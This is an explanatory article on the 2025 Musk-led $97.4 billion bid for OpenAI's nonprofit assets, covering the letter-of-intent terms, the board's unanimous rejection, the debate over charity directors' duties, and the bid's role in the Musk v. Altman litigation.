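# The Musk-led $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's nonprofit and the board's rejection of it (2025)

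## What the consortium offered, and for what

On 10 February 2025, Elon Musk and a group of investors offered about $97.4 billion for all the assets of OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit that controlled the maker of ChatGPT. The nonprofit's board unanimously refused four days later. Musk had helped found OpenAI but was by then competing with it and suing it, and the two sides still disagree about whether the offer was serious.

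### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a Delaware charity. Musk co-chaired its board, and Sam Altman, later its chief executive, was another founder. Within a few years its leaders concluded that advanced AI would take far more computing power than donations could pay for, and in 2019 they announced a for-profit subsidiary that investors and employees could hold stakes in. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, 100 times for the first round, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit.

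The nonprofit's board governed the for-profit. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake in the for-profit, and those directors could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might clash with the charity's mission. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that outperforms people at most paid work) benefits all of humanity. The for-profit's operating agreement, as quoted by the coalition Not For Private Gain, put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". The nonprofit therefore held the power to direct the business and a claim on whatever it earned above the caps, both of which a buyer might want.

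By the end of 2024 the board was planning to give up the first and trade in the second. OpenAI (2024) explained in a post of 27 December that investors able to supply the capital it now needed wanted ordinary shares. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in it "at a fair valuation determined by independent financial advisors" and would spend its money on charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* noted that investors who had put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not finish the change within two years.

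OpenAI has always objected to the word "conversion" for this plan, on the ground that the nonprofit would go on existing, and rich. That is true, but it leaves out the control. Rose Chan Loui, who heads a centre on nonprofit law at UCLA, put it simply on 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, a podcast from the days after the bid: the nonprofit would get stock and would no longer be in charge. (OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025, when, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, it announced that the nonprofit would keep control. In February the December plan still stood.)

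A charity may not transfer its property to private owners for less than it is worth, so the plan depended on a price for the nonprofit's assets, which OpenAI had not named. Musk said the nonprofit risked getting too little. On 7 January 2025 his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to open bidding so that a market could set the value of the assets. Toonkel and Jin (2025) reported the letter a month later in the *Wall Street Journal* story that broke the news of the bid.

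Musk had left OpenAI's board in February 2018 after the other founders refused to give him control of a planned for-profit or to fold OpenAI into Tesla, according to OpenAI's (2025) counterclaims in his lawsuit against it, which quote his emails from the time in support. He incorporated a rival, xAI, in March 2023. He sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, dropped the case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August, accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. In November he asked the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to block the restructuring while the case went on. She heard arguments on 4 February 2025 but had not ruled when Toberoff emailed the nonprofit's ten board members six days later.

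### The bidders

What he sent them was a letter of intent, a document that proposes the main terms of a deal and leaves the binding contract for later negotiation. It runs to four pages, the last of them an exhibit with the commercial terms. Toberoff (2025) wrote on behalf of a "consortium of investors" and named seven:

- X.AI Corp., Musk's AI company.
- Baron Capital Group, the fund manager Ron Baron's firm, with large holdings in Tesla and in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.
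- Valor Management, the firm of Antonio Gracias, an early SpaceX investor who once sat on Tesla's board.
- Atreides Management, whose founder, Gavin Baker, had invested in SpaceX in an earlier job and had publicly backed Musk's Tesla pay package.
- Vy Fund III, from Alexander Tamas's Vy Capital, which held stakes in SpaceX and other Musk companies.
- Emanuel Capital Management, the investment fund of Ari Emanuel, then head of the Hollywood company Endeavor.
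- Eight Partners VC, better known as 8VC, the venture firm of Joe Lonsdale, a vocal admirer of Musk.

TechCrunch's *These are the investors funding Musk's $97 billion OpenAI takeover attempt* is the source for most of these ties. The list of seven names ends with "and others," and Toberoff did not identify the others or break the price down by investor. The only contribution recorded in OpenAI's counterclaims is Baron's. According to OpenAI, he told CNBC that he had committed $5 million, about 0.005% of the price.

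Musk's name does not appear in the letter. The copy in the court file has Toberoff's name at the end, followed by four blank signature blocks marked "[BUYER]", although Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline for $97.4 billion 'all cash' OpenAI*, reported that Musk had signed it.

### The terms

The consortium offered to buy "all assets" of OpenAI, Inc. for approximately $97,375,000,000, which newspapers rounded to $97.4 billion. Toberoff based the figure on a "limited review" of OpenAI's past results and of financial projections "available to Buyer to date". OpenAI later replied that it had never published projections or given any to Musk or the other named investors. Both statements can be true if the consortium used second-hand numbers, since figures from private companies' fundraising often reach the press. How the consortium chose this sum later became a subject of testimony.

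The consortium also based its price on the assumption that OpenAI had accurately described, in public, its "ownership and complete control" of its for-profit entities. Stating this assumption was sensible because Microsoft and other investors had put billions into the for-profit and were negotiating with OpenAI over how much of the new company each would get. If the nonprofit turned out to control less than it had claimed, the consortium could cite the assumption as a reason to pay less.

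Toberoff wrote that the buyer "anticipates" paying the whole price in cash. This is the sharpest difference from OpenAI's own plan, which offered the nonprofit shares in a company it would no longer run. The consortium would not make closing contingent on third-party debt, so it could not walk away merely because a bank had refused to lend. It could still borrow, however, and Toberoff attached no bank letters or investor commitments, so the board could not tell from the letter whether the consortium had the money. xAI, its lead company, had recently raised $6 billion at a valuation of $40 billion, less than half the amount of the bid. Musk himself was rich enough that nobody could rule the bid out. The Star's *Elon Musk-led group makes US$97.4bil bid for control of OpenAI*, a Reuters report, put his Tesla shares at roughly $165 billion but judged that he had little leverage left with banks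 after his $44 billion purchase of Twitter.

The bid also depended on due diligence, a buyer's inspection of a target before it commits itself. The consortium wanted a full legal, financial and tax review of the nonprofit and its for-profit entities, including an audit, as well as a review of OpenAI's projections, "with a focus on the key drivers of revenue growth", and detailed discussions with management. OpenAI would open its facilities, books and records, and make particular staff available on reasonable request. The results had to satisfy the buyer "in its sole discretion", so the consortium could have reviewed everything and then withdrawn without giving a reason.

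The letter has no confidentiality clause, although one of the buyers competed directly with OpenAI. Companies usually sign a separate confidentiality agreement before they share their financial records, and the two sides could have done so here, but the letter does not include a proposal from Toberoff for one.

The consortium expected to close within thirty days of finishing its due diligence, but gave no date for finishing it. The deal would also need "any necessary consents or approvals", which Toberoff did not list, though the attorneys general of Delaware and California had both said publicly that they were already looking at OpenAI's restructuring. Texas law would govern the letter, and disputes would go to the federal court for the Western District of Texas or, failing that, to a state court in Austin. Musk lives in Texas, but OpenAI is a Delaware corporation with its offices in San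 Francisco, and the existing lawsuit was before a federal court in Oakland.

The letter would end on 10 May 2025, or earlier if the two sides signed a final contract, if they agreed in writing to stop, or if the consortium received OpenAI's written refusal to negotiate. Acceptance by the board would only have started negotiations, so if the board had said yes on 9 May, the letter would still have lapsed the next day. News reports called 10 May the board's deadline to accept or reject the offer, which made the date sound stricter than it was.

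### What a signature would have bound anyone to

The letter would have bound both sides to very little, and the buyers to less than OpenAI. Its first clause makes the whole deal conditional on a "mutually acceptable definitive agreement" and limits each side's rights and obligations in the transaction to those in that later contract. The letter could end in four ways, and in each case the only clause to survive would be the one requiring each side to pay its own lawyers, bankers and accountants.

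While the letter was in effect, the consortium would have owed OpenAI nothing else. It put down no deposit and offered no fee in case it walked away. If its board had countersigned, OpenAI would have had to give the access just described and use "reasonable efforts" to keep running the business in the ordinary course, "consistent with past practices". The second duty is standard, since a buyer wants to receive the business it inspected. But OpenAI was restructuring and in talks to raise up to $40 billion, and this duty might have given the consortium grounds to complain about either. It is hard to say how firmly a Texas court would have enforced the two clauses, but OpenAI could have ended both duties at any time by declining in writing.

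The letter has no exclusivity clause either, so the board could have signed it and gone on talking to other buyers.

The document proposed a price of $97.4 billion, but it contained no terms the board could accept and then enforce. Even if the directors had signed it the day it came, the consortium could still have read OpenAI's books and then decided whether to pay.

### What the assets were

Musk's bid was for the nonprofit's assets, as the letter showed. Some press accounts had him bidding for OpenAI and others for the nonprofit, but nobody can literally buy a charity, because it has no shares and no owner. *Obsolete* pointed this out on the day of the bid and correctly guessed that the assets were the target. In a post reproduced in SFist's *Elon Musk Bids to Buy OpenAI for $97.4 Billion* (2025), the journalist Dan Primack likewise understood Musk to be after the assets that Altman would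 himself have to buy to carry out the restructuring.

Before the letter was public, Chan Loui said on the podcast that there was another way to take over a charity. When one nonprofit rescues another, it typically provides cash in exchange for board seats. She thought Musk might do something similar and ask for a majority of the seats. The charity would then keep its company and its purpose, and the argument would be about who its new directors were.

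Toberoff's letter follows the other route and does not mention board seats. If the deal had closed on his terms, the consortium would have acquired the nonprofit's power over the for-profit and its right to profits above the caps. It would presumably also have acquired the power to decide when OpenAI has achieved AGI, which *Obsolete* attributes to the nonprofit's board. That decision would end OpenAI's obligation to share its technology with Microsoft. Investors and employees would have kept their capped interests, since the nonprofit did not own them. The nonprofit would have received about $97 billion and would no longer have controlled an AI company.

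For the charity, the offer was close to the plan that Musk was asking a judge to stop. Under both, the nonprofit would give up control of the business in return for compensation. The consortium offered cash instead of the shares OpenAI offered, and control would have gone to xAI and its partners instead of the new public benefit corporation. But Toberoff left the "structure of the Transaction" open pending tax and legal advice, so the final contract could have been different.

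### What Musk and Toberoff said in public

Toonkel and Jin's story, published on the Monday afternoon, gave the sum, the backers and statements from Musk and Toberoff, but not the conditions of the offer. OpenAI alleges that Toberoff gave the newspaper the offer letter before the board had received it. The conditions became public on the Wednesday, when OpenAI's lawyers filed the full letter in the lawsuit.

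Musk said it was time for OpenAI to become again the "open-source, safety-focused force for good it once was", and added, "We will make sure that happens." Open source here means publishing the technology for anyone to use. *Elon Musk-led group proposes buying OpenAI for $97.4 billion* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Toberoff went further, saying the consortium wanted to return OpenAI to its original charitable mission as a nonprofit research lab.

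The letter contains no undertaking to publish models, no safety commitment, and no promise to keep the rule in the operating agreement that puts the mission before profit. It also doesn't describe what xAI would do with OpenAI afterwards, though Toonkel and Jin reported that the two companies could merge. A letter of intent is mostly about price and process, and the final contract could have added such promises, so their absence does not prove that Musk was insincere. Still, Toberoff's heading for the exhibit called it the buyer's proposed "principal terms and conditions", and these did not include open source or safety. The return to a nonprofit lab is harder to reconcile with the letter, because selling all the charity's assets to xAI and six investment firms would take the lab out of the charity.

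Toberoff publicly gave a second reason that fits the letter better. He said that if Altman and the board were intent on going fully for-profit, it was "vital that the charity be fairly compensated" for losing control of the technology. A large cash price addresses that concern. But in the letter, the consortium offers to buy regardless of what OpenAI decides about its structure. Musk's lawyers made the bid conditional only later that week, when they said he would drop it if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan.

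Toonkel and Jin reported Toberoff as saying that the group was prepared to match or exceed any higher bid, and *Obsolete* reasoned from this that the board would have to explain taking anything less. The consortium's written statement, quoted in Law360's *Elon Musk-Led Group Makes $97.4B OpenAI Takeover Bid* (2025), was weaker. It said the investors were "prepared to consider matching or exceeding higher bids", which did not commit them to doing so. Toberoff's letter included neither version and left the final price to negotiation and due diligence, which could have lowered or raised it.

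## How the board refused, and whether it was free to

Sam Altman turned down the bid on the day it arrived, and the board rejected it four days later. Only the board had the power to refuse, so Altman's earlier response became part of the dispute.

### From Monday to Friday

On the afternoon of Monday, 10 February, Altman responded on X, which Musk had bought when it was called Twitter: "no thank you but we will buy twitter for $9.74 billion". The sum was a tenth of the bid and less than a quarter of what Musk had paid for Twitter. Musk replied, "Swindler." *Altman says 'no thank you' to reported Musk bid for OpenAI* (Clark and Metz, 2025) reports that OpenAI declined to comment.

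Altman also wrote to his staff that day, telling them the board was clear that the company had no interest in the "supposed bid", according to a report by The Information cited in The Independent's *Sam Altman enrages Elon Musk with mocking counter-offer for X*. He was in Paris for an AI summit and had not seen the offer when he turned it down, according to a New York Times column reprinted in the Oman Observer as *What's behind Elon Musk's hostile bid for control of OpenAI*. On Tuesday he said publicly that OpenAI was not for sale and that Musk was probably trying to slow it down.

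Mathews noted that the board had still not responded on Wednesday, 12 February, when both sides filed papers in the lawsuit. OpenAI filed first, attaching the letter of intent and arguing that the bid contradicted Musk's case. Musk's lawyers answered that he would withdraw the bid if the board would "preserve the charity's mission" and formally agree to "take the 'for sale' sign off its assets by halting its conversion". The Hill's *Musk will drop OpenAI offer if it remains a nonprofit* (2025) quotes them as saying that otherwise the charity must get "what an arms-length buyer will pay", meaning a buyer with no ties to the seller.

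Axios' *Musk lawyers say he'll drop bid for OpenAI* (2025) took the filing as further evidence that Musk cared less about owning OpenAI than about foiling Altman's plan. A longer extract in Xinhua's *Elon Musk to withdraw bid for OpenAI* (2025) allows a kinder reading, because the lawyers presented the bid as a serious offer that would matter "should" the charity's assets go on sale. Someone who opposes a sale can consistently want a good price if it happens anyway. But the filing is also consistent with Axios' reading, since the position suited Musk as a competitor by forcing OpenAI to either abandon a restructuring that its investors wanted or pay more for it.

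On Friday, 14 February, the board voted unanimously to reject the bid. Its chair, Bret Taylor, announced that "OpenAI is not for sale" and called the bid Musk's "latest attempt to disrupt his competition". He added that any reorganisation would strengthen the nonprofit. William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, sent the formal rejection to Toberoff.

### The grounds in Savitt's letter

The fullest published text of Savitt's letter, in Thurrott's *OpenAI Formally Rejects Buyout Offer*, is only five sentences long. Savitt began by describing the proposal as an offer for all the nonprofit's assets, "subject to numerous conditions". He then turned to Wednesday's court filing, which in his view had added "new material conditions". Because of that filing, he wrote, it was now apparent that the "much-publicized 'bid' is in fact not a bid at all". Finally he said that the proposal, "even as first presented",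 was "not in the best interests of OAI's mission and is rejected". (OAI is his abbreviation for the nonprofit.)

The argument about conditions is fairly weak. Takeover offers usually come with conditions, and the letter of intent already let the consortium withdraw after due diligence for any reason. A promise to withdraw in one particular case left OpenAI no worse off, and OpenAI could decide whether that case arose. The filing did weaken the impression that Musk wanted the assets, since he would apparently be content if nobody bought them.

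The refusal did not depend on Savitt being right about the filing, though. He rejected the proposal "even as first presented", citing only the mission, but didn't explain why the sale would be bad for it. He also said nothing about the price, the consortium's funding or the fact that its lead member competed with OpenAI.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Board Rejects $97.4 Billion Musk Bid to Take Company* (2025) quotes Andrew Nussbaum, a lawyer for the board, as saying earlier in the week that the directors' "sole fiduciary duty" was to the mission and that a competitor should not decide what served it best.

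The rejection also ended the letter of intent and made the 10 May deadline irrelevant. Under its terms, the letter would lapse once the consortium received OpenAI's written refusal to negotiate. Savitt did not use the word "negotiate", but he rejected the proposal outright and did not invite a better one.

### Why a charity's board is not an auctioneer

Taylor had dealt with a Musk bid before, as chair of Twitter's board in 2022, when Musk offered about $44 billion for the company. According to Levine (2025), in *Sure Elon Musk Might Buy OpenAI*, that board and its bankers discussed "exactly one question", whether the offer was more than Twitter was otherwise worth. They decided that it was and accepted. Musk then tried to back out, Twitter sued him, and he completed the purchase that October. Savitt represented Twitter in that lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive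 Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

Both men therefore had reason to wonder whether Musk would go through with a purchase. They also knew that he had completed the Twitter purchase in 2022 because Twitter had a signed contract it could take to court. The letter of intent gave OpenAI no such contract.

Twitter's directors had asked only about money because directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Delaware law can narrow their task further when the company is being sold. The rule comes from a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision on the takeover fight for Revlon, a cosmetics company whose board had favoured one bidder partly to protect its debtholders. The court held that once the company's break-up had become inevitable, the directors had to get the best price for the shareholders and could not prefer a bidder for someone else's sake. Later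 decisions applied the rule to sales of control.

The Revlon rule does not cover every unwanted offer, and a board that has not put its company up for sale can generally refuse one and stick to its own plans. Joel Fleming, a securities litigator quoted in NBC New York's *OpenAI rejects Musk's takeover offer*, said directors of for-profit companies typically face no legal exposure when they "just say no". He saw "even less reason to think that directors would face any legal risk" at a nonprofit.

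TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises a technology talk show, suggested that Musk's bid might have triggered the Revlon rule at OpenAI, though it called the matter unclear. The rule is a poor fit because it protects shareholders who may be about to lose their last chance to be paid for control, and the nonprofit has no shareholders. The for-profit had investors, but the consortium was not offering to buy their interests. Meyer (2025) points out in *Bret Taylor faced off against Elon Musk in the Twitter takeover drama* that the nonprofit's directors owed those investors no fiduciary duty either.

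A charity's directors owe their loyalty to its purpose, as Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, said in *Elon Musk's $97bn offer is a headache for Sam Altman's OpenAI* (2025). The article added that this duty might give the board more room to refuse. Charles Elson, who holds a chair in corporate governance at the University of Delaware, told Meyer that the nonprofit's goals were "the guidepost" for Taylor's response.

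Nell Minow, of the governance consultancy ValueEdge Advisors, went furthest, saying the directors would need "a reason that has nothing to do with money" before handing OpenAI to someone with different goals, even if OpenAI were struggling to stay solvent. In her view, directors who sold to Musk just because he offered the most would be neglecting their duty.

### What the board had to do before saying no

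Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, told Bloomberg that the board was on "perfectly solid footing to say no". Rose Chan Loui, the nonprofit-law specialist at UCLA, took the bid more seriously than most. She said the directors did not have to accept it, but she thought they had to consider it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she argued that OpenAI had opened the market by announcing that it would compensate the nonprofit for its interest, so the board had to analyze the money in any outside offer, the effect on the charitable purpose and the bidder's credibility. If the directors preferred their own plan, she said, they would have to explain why the nonprofit's interest was worth less than Musk's figure or why they were "offering something better" (Goldman, 2025, *Elon Musk's OpenAI bid creates a legal maze and investor uncertainty*).

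A duty to consider an offer requires much less than a duty to negotiate. The directors could have asked the consortium where its money would come from, who would run OpenAI and whether the buyers would bind themselves to any safety commitments. If price had been the obstacle, negotiating might have produced a higher offer. But if the directors believed that no sale to Musk's group could serve the mission, they had no reason to seek a higher price.

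An auction would have been even harder to reconcile with that belief, because the highest bidder wins. Toberoff had asked the attorneys general for one in January. Business Law Today (2025) describes a less demanding rule, under which a nonprofit's board need not sell to a hostile bidder but must get fair market value if it does sell its assets. Competing bids or an independent appraisal can show that a price is fair.

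OpenAI said that the directors had reviewed the proposal, but it is unclear whether they carried out the analysis that Chan Loui described. Neither Taylor's statement nor Savitt's letter gives the length of their discussion or any advice they took from bankers, and neither compares the cash with the shares that the nonprofit was due to receive under the December plan. Minow had recommended hiring expert consultants and getting formal legal opinions, partly to buy time. The closest thing to an account from inside the boardroom is Taylor's testimony at the 2026 trial. In Lopatto's (2026) paraphrase, he said that the directors did not think it appropriate for one person to control the mission.

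Toberoff argued that Altman and Taylor had made up their minds in advance. In The New York Times' *OpenAI Rejects Elon Musk's $97.4 Billion Bid for Control of the Company* (2025), he said that they had rejected the bid while stating that they had not yet received it, even though the board had "strict fiduciary duties" to consider it in good faith.

The record supports him, at least on Altman. Chan Loui called Altman's post a slip because the decision belonged to the nonprofit's board, which was supposed to act at arm's length from the company he ran. She wondered whether he had met with the other directors before saying publicly what they would do.

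Altman had a conflict of interest. Under the December plan, the company he ran would leave the nonprofit's control, and a high outside offer could make that more expensive. He might also have gained personally. Bloomberg had reported in September 2024 that he would get a 7% stake if OpenAI became a for-profit business, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Rejects Elon Musk's $97.4 Billion Bid to Buy the Company*.

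Altman was one of the ten directors. Taylor and Savitt both called the decision unanimous without saying whether he had voted. The other nine had enough votes to reject the bid without him, but a unanimous vote does not show how independently of him they reached their view.

None of this proves a breach of duty. Delaware courts generally presume that directors acted in good faith and on adequate information until a challenger shows otherwise, and four days is not clearly too little time to consider a four-page letter. Altman's post made the process look bad, but proving that it was flawed would take evidence from inside the boardroom.

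### "Not for sale"

Toberoff also objected to Taylor's claim that OpenAI was not for sale. He said the directors were plainly selling the charity's control of the business, but "selling it to themselves at a fraction of what Musk has offered". OpenAI had not named a price, so his comparison relied on press reports. He was largely right that the board was selling control, because giving it up in return for shares is a sale in substance. The December plan would also free the operating company from its duty to advance the nonprofit's purposes, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* observed.

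Taylor's statement is defensible if he meant that OpenAI was not looking for an outside buyer. The distinction matters for a charity, because its purpose may depend on who takes over. Defenders of the refusal could argue that handing OpenAI to Musk would defeat the mission at any price. In 2017, years before xAI existed, fellow founder Ilya Sutskever warned Musk by email against any arrangement under which Musk "could become a dictator" if he wanted to. OpenAI quotes the email in its counterclaims, and its date shows that OpenAI did not invent the objection to fend off this bid.

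Before the letter of intent became public, Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Chan Loui, said he doubted that the board could use the mission as a defence, because the nonprofit would survive the deal with its purpose intact. The letter strengthened that defence, since the charity would lose its AI company altogether. But the charity would have about $97 billion, and its certificate of incorporation, as Chan Loui summarised it, allows it to pursue its purpose by funding AI research. To reject the money for the mission's sake, the directors had to believe that controlling OpenAI would do more good than anything that sum could pay for.

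Obsolete describes a December 2024 court brief in which the advocacy group Encode called control over the development of AGI a "priceless" charitable asset that nobody should sell at any price. Not For Private Gain later argued that removing the nonprofit's control would itself violate the directors' duty. Both groups were arguing against OpenAI's own restructuring. If control was too valuable to sell to Musk for $97 billion in cash, the directors also needed a good reason to give it up for shares.

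They also had to account for what the nonprofit would do afterwards. Chan Loui explained that a charity may change its purpose only if the old one has become illegal, impossible, impracticable or wasteful (meaning the charity has more assets than the purpose needs). The new purpose must also stay as close as possible to the old. She thought only impracticability was even arguable here, on the ground that investors would not invest more while the nonprofit kept control. The December plan's grants for health care, education and science were further from the original purpose than AI research would have been.

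The board's best reply is that its plan would leave OpenAI with a stated public purpose and the nonprofit with a large shareholding, while Musk's group had promised neither. That is a real difference, though Chan Loui described a public benefit corporation's purpose as "purely aspirational" compared with a charity's legal commitment.

The directors' refusal of Musk was also easier to defend legally than their own restructuring plan, which would face stricter review. Delaware's attorney general had said the restructuring must satisfy the "entire fairness" test, which Delaware courts use for deals in which insiders have a conflict of interest. The test requires both a fair process and a fair price.

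Four days after the vote, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's leaders were considering new ways to govern the restructured company. One option would let the nonprofit's board keep some of its powers, which could help it block hostile takeovers and overrule other investors.

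## How both sides used the bid in Musk v. Altman

The letter of intent became an exhibit two days after it arrived. OpenAI first used it to argue that Musk wanted the nonprofit's assets for himself, and later sued him, alleging that he had never meant to buy them. Musk's lawyers twice tried to keep the bid out of the case, then raised it themselves before the jury.

### The letter and the injunction

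When Toberoff sent the letter, Judge Gonzalez Rogers was still deciding whether to block the restructuring until trial. On 12 February 2025, OpenAI asked her to let it add the letter to the record. Six days after Musk's lawyers argued that the nonprofit's assets should stay inside the charity, he offered to buy all of them for a group led by his own AI company. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Elon Musk's $97 billion offer for OpenAI's assets*, OpenAI concluded that he had sued for financial and competitive gain, and that the injunction he wanted was "an improper bid to undermine a competitor".

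Musk's lawyers replied the same day, calling the offer "entirely irrelevant" unless the judge refused the injunction and OpenAI then converted with the approval of the tax authorities and the two attorneys general. They also cited Altman's quick refusal as an example of his "self-dealing".

OpenAI's argument was about Musk's motive, which was not the main issue before the judge. To get a preliminary injunction, a party must show, among other things, that it is likely to win at trial and that without the injunction it would suffer harm that money cannot repair. The letter could have hurt Musk on the question of harm, since an offer of $97.4 billion in cash implies that money could compensate the charity for losing its business. But his chance of winning depended on what OpenAI's founders had promised in its early years, not on anything he did in 2025.

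Gonzalez Rogers denied the injunction on 4 March, and her central reason did not depend on the bid. Musk claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, which would require OpenAI to use them for their intended purpose. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her as writing that this threshold question "remains a toss-up", so he had not shown a sufficient likelihood of winning. She also cited evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. His emails from 2017, when he demanded control of a planned for-profit, would support that even without the letter of intent. She did think the public interest probably justified an early trial on the charitable trust claim.

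### OpenAI sues over the bid

On 9 April OpenAI filed counterclaims against Musk and xAI, but not the other bidders. It described the bid as the latest part of a long campaign of harassment that also included Musk's withdrawn 2024 lawsuit, a demand for company records and his posts on X attacking the company. Both of its legal claims, though, were about the bid.

In April OpenAI alleged that the bid was a "sham", reversing its earlier reading of the letter. In February it had argued that the letter contradicted Musk's lawsuit. That argument required the offer to be sincere, because someone who never intends to take assets out of a charity can consistently ask a judge to keep them there. OpenAI could argue in either case that Musk wanted to slow down a competitor.

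OpenAI's first claim was for unfair competition, under a California statute that covers both unfair and fraudulent business practices. OpenAI argued that the bid was unfair because Musk meant it to weaken a competitor's ability to raise money, contrary to the policy of the antitrust laws, and fraudulent because he had misled the public into believing that he wanted to buy the assets. The second claim was for interfering with OpenAI's relationships with investors, employees and customers. Such a claim requires conduct that is wrongful in its own right, and OpenAI relied on the alleged unfair competition. The second claim therefore depended on the first, but it allowed OpenAI to seek damages, including punitive damages. OpenAI sought restitution and a court order against further interference under the first claim.

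OpenAI argued that the bid was a sham, partly because it included no proof of financing, which is a fair point given the size of the sum. OpenAI also said that none of the investors had inspected the business, but a letter of intent normally comes before due diligence.

OpenAI also quoted Ron Baron, one of the bidders. In a CNBC interview that touched on his $5 million commitment, Baron said he had done very little work on the bid. According to OpenAI, he also suggested that its purpose, as Musk had pitched it to him, was to obtain "discovery" and get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. (Discovery is how each side in a lawsuit gets documents and testimony from the other.) If Baron meant that literally, it is the most damaging public statement by anyone in the consortium. It also fits a letter that would have given xAI access to OpenAI's books without committing the buyers to anything. But every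 buyer wants to see a company's internal information, and Baron said he was not following the matter closely.

OpenAI alleged that the price was a joke, a reference to 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks's science fiction novel *Look to Windward*, and cited a *Guardian* column. Musk has named SpaceX craft after ships in Banks's novels, and his family office, Excession, shares its name with a Banks novel. But the letter offered $97.375 billion, which produces the digits 974 only after rounding. The joke is possible, but OpenAI offered no evidence from the people who set the figure.

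### What harm the bid did

OpenAI said the consortium had harmed it by putting a public price on the nonprofit's assets and promising to match higher bids, which interfered with the valuation that the restructuring required. It also said the prospect of Musk in charge could frighten investors, raise its cost of capital, and unsettle employees, who knew that he had cut about 80% of Twitter's staff within six months of buying it.

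OpenAI mostly described harm that might happen later. It wrote that the bid "may ultimately raise" its cost of capital and that further bids could impair its work. It also alleged that relations with investors had already become more costly. But on 31 March, nine days before it filed, OpenAI had announced a funding round of up to $40 billion. The bid had evidently not deterred the largest investors, although it might have affected their terms.

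The cost of responding to the bid would be the easiest harm to prove, but it was also the smallest. OpenAI said that its board had met to discuss the letter, commissioned legal and financial analyses of the terms and asked senior employees for briefings. This is a fuller account of the directors' four days than Taylor or Savitt gave in February, and it partly answers the complaint that they never considered the offer. But OpenAI gave this account in a pleading, where it had reason to stress how much work the bid had caused. It also did not say whether the analyses compared Musk's cash with the shares the nonprofit was due to receive.

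### Why the judge let the counterclaims proceed

Musk moved to dismiss the counterclaims in May. According to MLex's *Musk moves to dismiss OpenAI counterclaims in US suit over for-profit status* (2025), his lawyers argued that communications with government officials and opposing counsel were "lawful, justified, and protected". They relied on the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which protects people who petition the government, including through the courts, and on California's litigation privilege, which shields most statements people make in connection with a lawsuit. According to The Star's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025), Musk wanted the judge to delay the counterclaims if she would not dismiss them.

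On 12 August Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims. According to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025), she considered Musk's promotion of the bid in the media too far removed from courthouse advocacy for the litigation privilege to cover it. A private letter to the board might have been easier to defend, but Toberoff had also gone to the *Wall Street Journal*. Swift's *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition* (2025) reports that the surviving claims centred on the public sharing of the letter.

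The judge considered whether OpenAI's allegations would make a valid claim if they were true, as courts do at this stage of a lawsuit. She did not find that the bid was a sham. *Sam Altman finally stood up to Elon Musk* (Belanger, 2025) quotes her as writing that it was enough for OpenAI "to allege that the bid was a sham and designed to mislead", since it had also alleged actual harm. She criticized both parties, writing that the "gamesmanship of both sides" was "obvious, as each flip flops".

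Gonzalez Rogers gave Musk his delay. Everything in the counterclaims had happened after the events he was suing over, so she split the case and postponed OpenAI's claims until after a first trial on Musk's.

In a filing of 21 August, OpenAI disclosed that Musk, in sworn answers to its questions, had named Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as someone he had talked to about the bid, including possible financing or investment. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent. OpenAI wanted the court to make Meta hand over its documents on the subject, and Meta objected that OpenAI should get them from Musk and xAI.

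The approach to Zuckerberg gives some support to both accounts of the bid. Someone bidding only for publicity has less need to seek money in private, so the approach is some evidence that Musk wanted the offer to be credible. But Meta also competed with OpenAI, and its involvement would have made the bid look even more like an attempt by competitors to get OpenAI's technology.

### The bid in front of the jury

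Before the trial, Musk's lawyers tried again to keep the bid out of evidence, this time in a broader motion to exclude evidence about xAI's business and its chatbot, Grok. Gonzalez Rogers granted part of the motion on 25 March 2026. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called Musk's involvement in xAI "highly relevant" because his credibility and financial incentives were at issue, but said she would not allow a "mini-trial" about the company. She did not rule on the bid separately. She also allowed OpenAI's witnesses to say that OpenAI had negotiated with the attorneys general, but not what the attorneys general had decided.

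When Musk's case went to trial in Oakland on 27 April, two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint remained: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted as much as $134 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, a court order making OpenAI a nonprofit research organisation again, and the removal of Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder. His lawyers had good reason not to bring up the bid, because jurors might ask why a man who wanted OpenAI to be a charity had tried to buy the charity's assets for his own company.

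The bid came up on 30 April, at the end of testimony by Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money and runs his family office. The Verge's *The craziest part of Musk v. Altman* reports that a colleague passed a note to the lawyer questioning Birchall, and the lawyer then asked Birchall whether he was familiar with xAI's bid. Birchall said a lawyer had asked California's attorney general to make sure the nonprofit's assets were properly valued. As he understood it, Altman was negotiating on "both sides of the table" to push their value down. He said the bid was an attempt to "create a market bid that would need to be considered by the attorney general".

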